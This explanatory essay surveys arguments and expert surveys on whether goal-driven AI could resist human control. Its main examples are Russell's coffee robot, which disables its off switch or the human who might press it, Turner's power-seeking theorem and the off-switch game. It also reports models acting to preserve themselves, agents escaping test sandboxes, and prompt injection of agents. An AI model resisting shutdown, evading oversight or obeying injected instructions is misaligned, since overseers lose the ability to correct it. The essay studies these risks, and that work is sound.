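In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, lists arguments from fellow researchers that he thinks "hardly merit refutation". The first is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI. The next is that machines have never killed millions of people, and therefore never will.

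The inference about calculators fails because being superhuman at arithmetic doesn't give a device any way to take over anything. A calculator cannot make plans, learn about its surroundings or send a message. People who worry about superhuman AI mean a system that is better than people at those things, and a calculator's record is almost no evidence about such a system. Likewise, the fact that calculators had been superhuman at arithmetic for decades without ever beating anyone at Go was no reason in 2015 to expect AlphaGo to lose.

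This would be an unfair summary of Etzioni, whose comparison is mainly about the calculator's lack of purposes, not its harmless record. Russell doesn't present it as a summary of Etzioni, whom he quotes elsewhere in the article accusing worried people of Luddism and complaining that they ignore AI's benefits. Still, Etzioni's comparison partly generalizes from particular programs. His remark that Watson has no interest in *Wheel of Fortune* is about one program, and in 2016 he extended his verdict on AlphaGo to every AI system in existence.

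A closer match in Russell's article is the view of Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build it in. Russell replies that a machine may avoid being switched off simply because being off would prevent it from achieving the objective it was given. If Russell is right, the off switch Etzioni wanted would need to be impregnable to the machine as well as to careless staff.

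Russell also relies on Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver. Etzioni could agree, since he told his Stevens audience that self-driving cars "don't decide where to go". He is reassured that a smarter machine won't invent a bad goal, while Bostrom worries that it won't correct one either. Both can be true of the same machine, in which case its safety depends on the goal people gave it. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, complained that Etzioni's 2016 article on a survey of researchers did not even address Bostrom's case.

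In the hard-disk story, Etzioni thought the assistant needed common sense, and a better-informed assistant would certainly know that people value datasets they have spent years on. Russell discusses a similar view from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that the program might understand perfectly well, but would have no reason to avoid the trouble if its goal did not account for it. The assistant could know that Etzioni would be upset and still delete the files if its objective measured only free space. Developers now train assistants on people's judgments of whole answers, which gives the assistants some reason to take the upset into account. Common sense alone would not guarantee that they do, and how well the training works is an empirical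 question.

### "Power tools, but still tools"

By early 2026 Etzioni was helping to build agents himself. He had co-founded Vercept, a startup whose agent reads a user's screen, finds the buttons and carries out tasks. In an interview with GeekWire, he disagreed with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had described AI as a new digital species. "These are still tools," Etzioni said. "Power tools, but still tools working on our behalf."

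Etzioni warned that an AI agent might save an hour and a half of work on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. He also called Moltbook, a social network that had drawn 1.6 million AI agents in a weekend, a "security nightmare". The agents ran on their users' own machines with access to private information, and they read text posted by strangers. That exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. He also feared that people would use thousands of agents to flood elections, even school-board races, with coordinated fake media.

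A power tool is a better comparison than a calculator, and a more worrying one, because it can injure someone without any intent. But unlike a drill, an agent has autonomy of means, since it decides which buttons to press. "On our behalf" is also doubtful in the case Etzioni was describing, because an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instruction is working for the stranger. In 2014 he had said that the autonomous programs were not intelligent and that the intelligent ones had almost no autonomy. An agent that navigates a computer on its own has a good deal of both, at least in the sense in which he called viruses autonomous. In his table, it would be closer to people than AlphaGo is.

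Etzioni has since advised people to limit what agents may do. One of the 20 habits he recommended in August is to decide once what AI may never do on your behalf (Etzioni, 2026, *Etzioni on AI: Become a power user*). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' servers during tests. According to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner.

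In the autumn Etzioni debated the OpenAI breakout with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who is much more pessimistic about AI. They disagreed about whether it was rogue AI or human error, according to Etzioni (2026), *Etzioni on AI: Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*. They agreed that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, the moderator, Rikki Schlott, quotes Etzioni on the politics of regulation: "I worry more about human stupidity than about artificial intelligence." The two worries are hard to separate in the case of access, because giving an agent more access than it needs is a human mistake, but the damage depends on what the agent can do with it.

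## The coffee-fetching robot: whether a goal is enough to make a machine dangerous

Russell illustrates his reply to LeCun with a robot whose owner sends it to fetch a cup of coffee. This is its only goal, and it follows whichever plan is most likely to get the coffee delivered. The robot has an off switch, and it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that someone will switch the robot off on its way, and nothing else can go wrong. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability 0.8. If it first disables the switch, and the detour lowers its chance of success by 0.01, it succeeds with probability 0.99. A robot that picks the action most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no will to live. The same rule would make it switch itself off if that made the coffee more likely to arrive.

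The robot gains by disabling the switch only when the chance of shutdown is greater than the penalty for preventing it, so at a chance of 0.005 it would leave the switch alone. The result also depends on what the robot can take into account. AlphaGo could consider only positions in Go, so it could neither foresee an engineer pulling out the plug nor do anything about it. The coffee robot's plans cover the room it stands in, including the switch and the person next to it.

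A goal alone is not enough to make a machine dangerous. The machine also needs a model of the world that includes its off switch, a way to interfere with the switch, and an objective that leaves out whatever the interference would damage. None of these is a will, and the robot's goal came from its owner. Unless fetching coffee counts as a goal of its own, the robot is a counterexample to the premise that only a machine with a will or goals of its own can do harm on its own.

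### Instrumental goals and a theorem about them

Staying switched on is an instrumental goal for the robot, one it pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued more generally in 2008 that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012, and researchers now call it instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, gave an early example. He imagined that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the whole planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

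Such examples could be unrepresentative, since worried people choose them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined what holds for most goals. They used Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical models where an agent chooses actions to move between states and collects a reward that depends on the state.

Suppose a robot in such a world is at a fork. If it goes left, someone shuts it down for good. If it goes right, it can settle in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. Each of the four outcomes carries a reward, and the robot heads for the highest. If the rewards are drawn at random, independently and from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, leaving ties aside. The draw isn't biased against shutdown, but the robot goes right three times in four because three of the four outcomes are there.

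The theorem holds for any set of rewards, random or not. It is based on counting the ways to assign them to states. Rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 9 falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on one of the three rooms or places to the right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that whenever one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Containing a copy means that swapping some states around would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one.

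They also define power, roughly, as the reward an agent can expect from a position, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average. A position from which the robot can choose between two outcomes is worth about 0.67, because the robot can pick the better one, and a choice of three is worth 0.75. Keeping options open is therefore a way of seeking power in this sense.

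Pac-Man is a larger example. A player who runs into a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. The best long-run strategy avoids the ghost under most ways of assigning rewards, and most of these are nothing like the game's real scoring.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about optimal policies, which are rules for choosing actions that get an agent the most reward possible. It applies only if the world has a finite number of states and the agent can see which one it is in. For the result about shutdown, the agent's only goal must also be to maximize its average reward over the very long run. The coffee robot does not meet that condition, because its task ends with the delivery.

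Trained systems may not meet these conditions. In most real tasks, the system can observe only part of its situation, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even learned policies that outperform people are rarely optimal. Training produces whatever policy scored well in the situations that came up. If none of those situations involved an off switch, a high score is little evidence of how the system would behave near one. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to imperfect policies, but they leave the proof to future work.

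"Most goals" also means most of the possible ways to assign rewards, counted equally, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. An engineer who put the highest reward on shutdown would get a robot that turned left at once. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. The count also depends on how someone describes the world. If being off in the kitchen, the hall and the garden counted as three separate outcomes, the left side of the fork would have as many outcomes as the right.

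The theorem also does not establish that an agent with more options leaves people with fewer. A robot that stays switched on in the garden may harm nobody. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking in their sense disempowers others. The three-in-four figure is therefore not a forecast about real machines. The theorem does show that a good enough planner would avoid shutdown for a wide range of goals, without needing any special instinct to do so.

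### Drives that come from evolution

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019) that people expect machines to seek power because people are primates. Intelligence helped our ancestors to dominate one another, so we confuse being clever with wanting to be in charge. But intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do", they wrote. Animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

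Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. *The Selfish Machine* explains the optimists' position by contrasting AI with aliens, which would plausibly be selfish like us if they had also evolved by natural selection. An essay on the website Human Progress argues that people can make AI systems cooperative because they domesticate them, but it warns against letting the systems evolve in uncontrolled competition.

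Like Etzioni and Bostrom, Pinker treats goals and intelligence as separate. In a conversation with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he cites David Hume's view that reason cannot set its own goals. Russell largely agrees on this point and traces a similar idea to Aristotle, who wrote that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal.

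But the coffee robot can still be dangerous even if means and ends are independent. Its owner chose its goal, coffee, and disabling the off switch is only a means of getting it. Zador and LeCun themselves define intelligence as the ability to apply knowledge "in pursuit of a goal". A machine that does this well will look for obstacles, and an off switch may be one of them. The evolutionary argument is a good reply to people who expect a machine to want power for its own sake, as Skynet seems to in the *Terminator* films. It is a much weaker reply to Russell, who never assumed that a machine would want this.

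Pinker adds that reason pushes people who depend on one another towards fairness, because nobody can persuade others by insisting that only his own interests count. That may well be true of people, but a robot that can disable its own off switch doesn't have to persuade anyone.

Language models further complicate the evolutionary argument, because they learn from text written by people, who did evolve. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, on why some models appear to act to preserve themselves, for instance when they find out that a new version will replace them. Bengio's instrumental explanation is that staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. He thinks imitation may reinforce this tendency, since self-preservation is everywhere in human writing. If so, a machine could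 pick up something like an evolved drive without evolving and without anyone deciding to build it in. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, and they call for different remedies. Filtering the training text might reduce imitation, but the coffee robot would still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

### The exchange between LeCun and Russell

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and a long argument followed in the comments. Russell offered a harsher version of the coffee robot, in which a human might switch the robot off and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button carries no penalty, so if there is any chance of shutdown, the robot's best plan includes pressing it. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation and said it involved no hatred or built-in survival instinct.

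Zador doubted that violence was the best plan, because people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. In the earlier example, the robot succeeds with probability 0.8 if it leaves the human alone. If attacking someone meant that other people would stop it three times in ten, it would succeed with probability 0.7, so it would do better not to attack. Zador is right that violence is a poor plan for a machine that people can easily overpower. He also suggested that an omnipotent robot wouldn't need violence, since it could put a force field around its switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

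LeCun wrote that once the coffee has arrived, the robot no longer has any reason to stay switched on. This is true of a single errand but not of a standing order to have coffee ready every morning. He also thought that a second machine, designed only to stop the dangerous one, would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Perhaps it would, but the second machine also needs an objective, and its designers could make the same sort of mistake in choosing it.

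His main answer was that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it an open-ended objective without safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people, but manufacturers fit brakes. In the coffee robot, a safeguard could be a penalty in the objective. If the designers subtract 0.5 whenever the robot touches its switch, disabling the switch scores 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, and the robot leaves it alone. But if the robot can instead lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, and still succeed with probability 0.95, it locks the door, because the penalty doesn't cover doors. Richard Mallah, another participant, similarly objected that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective. He added that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

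LeCun expected designers to make mistakes, like those in early jetliners that lost their wings, and he wanted people to correct the objective as problems appeared. He pointed out that Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell thought the example supported his own view, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, since the objective did damage before the company replaced it.

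The company could replace it because its software could not interfere. The coffee robot would have a reason to interfere, since changing its objective from coffee to tea makes coffee less likely, just as switching it off does. LeCun's remedy therefore works only if the machine can't prevent the correction or its objective gives it no reason to. LeCun nearly said this himself when he suggested that they might disagree only about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose bad objective nobody could modify. Bengio, who took part in the discussion, thought they also differed in how much risk they would accept. A 99.9% chance of solving the problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

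LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate. The orangutan shows that a fairly intelligent animal can get by without seeking power. But an animal that lives alone and finds its own food may gain little from dominating others, and if so, it wouldn't try to even if it reasoned well about how to reach its goals. Orangutans do avoid leopards, but evolution can explain that without an instrumental goal of survival.

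His strongest point in 2019 was that people trained the AI systems of the time in advance to optimize an objective, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to that objective. An image classifier, for example, labels pictures and has no plan that a shutdown could interrupt. Some machines could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in games and simple simulations, but nobody had a good design for one that worked in the real world. This was a fair reason for calm about the systems of 2019, but it depended on how they worked, so it needs checking again as designs change.

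### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and is now executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs, where he runs research. He still doesn't expect people to lose control of AI. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss what happens when AI systems are better than people at scientific research. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match human intelligence in every domain, but he says "we will still be their boss" and will tell them what to work on. He compares the relationship to that between a professor and a doctoral student, except that the student is supposed to become autonomous eventually.

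The machines he hopes to build resemble the coffee robot more than today's chatbots do. He wants a system that uses a world model to predict the results of its actions. Someone would specify a target state, and the system would search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. He says a language model by itself does no such search. If he succeeds, he will have built the kind of design he said in 2019 that nobody had, and Russell's argument will apply to it fairly directly. He could answer that an explicit objective gives a planner's designers an obvious place to add safeguards. That seems a real advantage over a language model, because nobody can identify which of a language model's numbers make up its goals, if it has any.

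In an interview with Fortune in October, LeCun said he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, deluded. He attributed the recent incidents with rogue AI agents to leaky sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). A sandbox is a sealed-off part of a computer system where engineers can run software without it affecting anything outside.

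A leak in a sandbox explains how an agent could get out, but a calculator in the same sandbox would stay where it was. To explain why the agent left, we also have to look at what it was trying to do. The incidents fit LeCun's view that engineers will make mistakes and then fix them. They fit less well with his comparison to brakes, because the companies had safeguards that were meant to act as brakes, and these failed.

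### The off-switch game

Russell thinks designers should stop giving machines a fixed objective and should leave them uncertain about what people want, rather than add more penalties. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex about Russell's book *Human Compatible*, explains the idea with a robot whose owner asks for paperclips. The robot treats the request as evidence about the owner's preferences, which are its real objective. If it starts turning the dog into paperclips and the owner lunges for the off switch, the robot takes this as further evidence that carrying on would probably make things worse by the owner's standards, so it lets the owner switch it off.

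Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues turned this into a mathematical model, the off-switch game. Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It has three choices:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers, it proposes the action and waits. A well-informed human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

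Deferring to the human scores highest by this robot's objective because the human has information the robot lacks. The robot therefore leaves its switch working without needing an instinct for obedience. The coffee robot disables its switch for the same kind of reason, since doing so scores highest by its own objective.

The result holds only if the human's decisions are a good guide to what is good for him. Suppose he makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 5.5, which is still better than acting. But if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, deferring to the same human is worth less than acting.

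| Robot's probability that the action is good | Human error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 2 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.4 |

With equal stakes on both sides, as here, deferring is better than acting only when the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Yudkowsky has criticised the approach on similar grounds, arguing that once a machine has learned all it can about people's preferences, it gains nothing by letting them correct it. This does no harm if the machine's conclusions are right, but the off switch is meant for cases where they are wrong.

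The robot also has reason to defer only if waiting does little harm, and a self-driving car about to hit something has no time to ask. In the original example, deferring is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot would act without asking if the delay lost more than 4.

The hardest requirement is choosing which possibilities the robot considers from the start. *Book Review* retells an example of Russell's in which someone values paperclips at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, but a robot has excellent evidence that she values them at 80 cents. If the robot never considered that her preferences might depend on the day, no amount of evidence will lead it to the truth. It could become very confident and still be wrong, and by the arithmetic above a confident robot stops deferring. But if it considers every possible pattern of preferences, it will never learn anything general about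 her. *Book Review* quotes Russell's admission that there is "no working example" of a system that solves this problem, though he thinks current ideas in machine learning cover the general approach.

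## What surveys of AI experts and the public show

In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, most of whom had contributed to AI research for at least a decade. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it contained a single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who answered, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

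Etzioni published the results under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni's interpretation would count him among the experts who saw no threat. They wrote that the same logic would let people ignore catastrophic risks from climate change.

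The critics were right that a predicted date for superintelligence doesn't show how dangerous AI is. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2060 might have thought it would be a disaster, and one who answered "never" might still have feared autonomous weapons. Bostrom had asked about harm in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad on balance or catastrophic. Etzioni answered in November 2016 that he and his critics agreed that claims about risk should be judged by data. But his own data were about timing, and they predate the language models that people now argue about.

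### Field's tool and agent camps

Field asked more directly why experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten responded, giving a sample of 111. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers in a Cambridge fellowship programme. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety.

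Participants first rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four short passages, and rated the statements again. To write the statements, Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field then reworded the top nine.

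Field inferred the two camps from correlations between people's answers, without asking anyone to choose a camp. A correlation measures how far people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with another. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. Three of the linked statements make up what Field calls the view of AI as a controllable tool, and two make up the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The averages below are from before the reading.

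| Statement | View | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
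| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. All their averages are exact sevenths (2.57 is 18 divided by 7, for instance), so probably only seven people gave these ratings.

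Some people must have held beliefs from both camps, so it would also be a mistake to treat the other respondents as two opposing groups. Field gives no headcount for either camp, and a correlation of 0.25 is weak, since one answer then accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. If the same people rated every statement, at least 20% agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, because 43% and 77% add up to 120%. Those opinions are compatible, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a risk and still want engineers to work on it.

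Field's statement about tools is the closest to the calculator claim, but the phrase "their own goals" is ambiguous. Someone persuaded by Russell's coffee robot example could agree that the robot has no goals of its own and still deny that people can always turn it off. The word "spontaneously" in the statement about self-preservation is similarly ambiguous. Russell's robot disables its switch without any drive that arises on its own, so a respondent could reject the main "agent" statement and still fully share Russell's worry.

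Some respondents also gave their view of the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One made nearly the same argument as Etzioni, writing that intelligence and autonomy are independent of each other and that language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another said it was a misconception that people can turn AIs off if they behave badly.

### Whether sceptics just haven't read the arguments

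Many respondents knew little about AI safety research. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the example of the coffee robot and its off switch, or had only heard the name. About 16% knew a little about it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract understates familiarity with the term by saying that only 21% "had heard of" it. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests, or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

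Respondents who knew AI safety terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

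That explanation is possible, but the figures fit others equally well. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and Field recruited several respondents through a safety fellowship, where they would have picked up both the terms and the concern. The numbers are also small, since only about 26 people knew scalable oversight well and 15% of them is four people. People can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Half of all respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most knew little or nothing about the term for the theory that predicts them.

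The reading passages are a better test because Field assigned them at random. Three were a piece by Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning about several technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, a news article about blocking malicious uses of AI, was the baseline. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to establish that the reading had any effect, and very different passages produced similar reactions. A passage that takes under five minutes to read may be too short to change anyone's mind, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, one would expect Russell's passage to have had a slightly larger effect.

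### Larger surveys of researchers

The best-known figures on expert worry come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large probabilities.

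That question doesn't mention a cause, so a respondent could have been thinking of a terrorist using AI to design a virus. Another version asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI systems. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the median was 10% on the version about control and 5% on all the others. Taken literally, these medians are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, and naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The answers are therefore better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

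*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely bad. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024, and its notice of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

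In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge. They surveyed 4,260 researchers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers into categories. One person wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software," but the most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Alignment and control made up 4.0% and existential risk 3.4%.

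The surveys asked different questions, so these percentages are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' figures, though they look much more reassuring. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about losing her job, because that seems more likely or closer. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" instead of a potential superintelligence. Their question does not fully support that conclusion, particularly as 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. The answers to the open question do show that, in mid-2024, few of the researchers who replied named machines escaping control as their main worry. About 4% of the people invited gave usable responses.

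Survey results can depend heavily on who replies. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a slightly reworded version of the extinction question. The average answer was about 50%, three times the researchers' mean. People who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent sizeable survey of experts that covered machines pursuing the wrong goals. From September to November 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk rated 24 risks over three rounds. After each round, they saw one another's ratings and reasons, without names, and could revise their own. One of the risks was "AI misalignment", which in the MIT catalogue that supplied the categories covers AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals or values. This includes goals that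 developers gave it by mistake, so the coffee robot would count.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 2030 at about 17% if organisations and governments took no further precautions, and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. They gave slightly higher figures, 21% and 12%, for weapons and cyberattacks, where people deliberately use AI to do harm. A catastrophe here included outcomes far short of extinction, such as more than a million deaths, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a bad enough software failure might cause without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. They add that misalignment was among the risks on which the experts disagreed most.

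Researchers' worries may also be shifting towards what AI systems do with little supervision. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at universities were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that this automation would cause explosive growth. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone could favour this without believing that machines will ever have goals of their own, for instance because of what criminals might do with them.

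### Free will and the public

No survey found so far asks AI experts directly whether machines have free will or autonomy. Field's statements about tools and self-preservation come closest, but neither distinguishes a system that chooses its own goals from one that only chooses how to pursue the goals it is given. The share of experts who accept the calculator claim as Etzioni meant it is therefore unknown.

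Twenty-five Spanish internet users, a very small sample of the public, answered questions about free will in an online questionnaire. It included two short stories about a man called John in a self-driving car. In one, John sits in the driver's seat without touching the steering wheel, and participants said whether the car acted freely. In the other, he is touching the wheel, and they said whether John acted freely. They also looked at a picture of a humanoid robot and one of a team of human presenters, and said whether each could feel fear, stress or satisfaction, and whether it could communicate, think or plan.

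The 25 volunteers attributed both mind and free will more readily to the people than to the machines. The difference was larger than chance would easily explain, but 25 people are too few to represent the public, even in Spain. The wording is also a problem, because the researcher took free will to mean control of oneself, other objects or a situation, while the participants saw only the word "freely". A self-driving car does control a situation in some sense, so those who answered no probably took the word to mean something more demanding, perhaps that the car could have refused to go.

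Larger polls of the public ask about AI's benefits and harms instead. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the public by Britain's Office for National Statistics. They found that 28% of the public thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. But both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. People can fear these harms without believing that AI has a will, because all three are things that people do with AI.

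## Calculators, thermostats and trained systems: tests for what counts as an agent

Field asked respondents whether future AI systems will have goals of their own, but did not define a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests. A pocket calculator, a thermostat and a trained game-playing program are good cases to try them on, because hardly anyone thinks a calculator has goals, and people are less sure about the other two.

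### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what an object will do. Someone taking the physical stance reasons from the laws of physics and the object's material make-up. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the object will do what its designer built it to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. On Dennett's account, people are justified in saying that a system has goals when the intentional stance helps them to predict it.

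Attributing wants and beliefs to a calculator doesn't help predict what it will do. Anyone who knows that it adds can predict that it will show 7 for 3 + 4. Assuming that it wants to show the correct sum and believes the sum is 7 still requires doing the addition, so the want and the belief contribute nothing to the prediction. They also don't help predict that the digits will fade when the battery runs low.

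Describing a trained game program by its goal helps a great deal in predicting what it will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which proposed moves. A mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, which nobody could use to predict a game by hand. The description "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter, and even a weak player can use it to predict that the network will defend a large group of stones under attack and will probably win the game. This works even though the network, without AlphaGo's search, only reacts to the current board and doesn't look ahead.

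The thermostat falls in between. Dennett regarded it as the simplest artefact that one can treat this way. We can describe its mechanism ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or its goal ("keep the room close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally short and lead to the same predictions.

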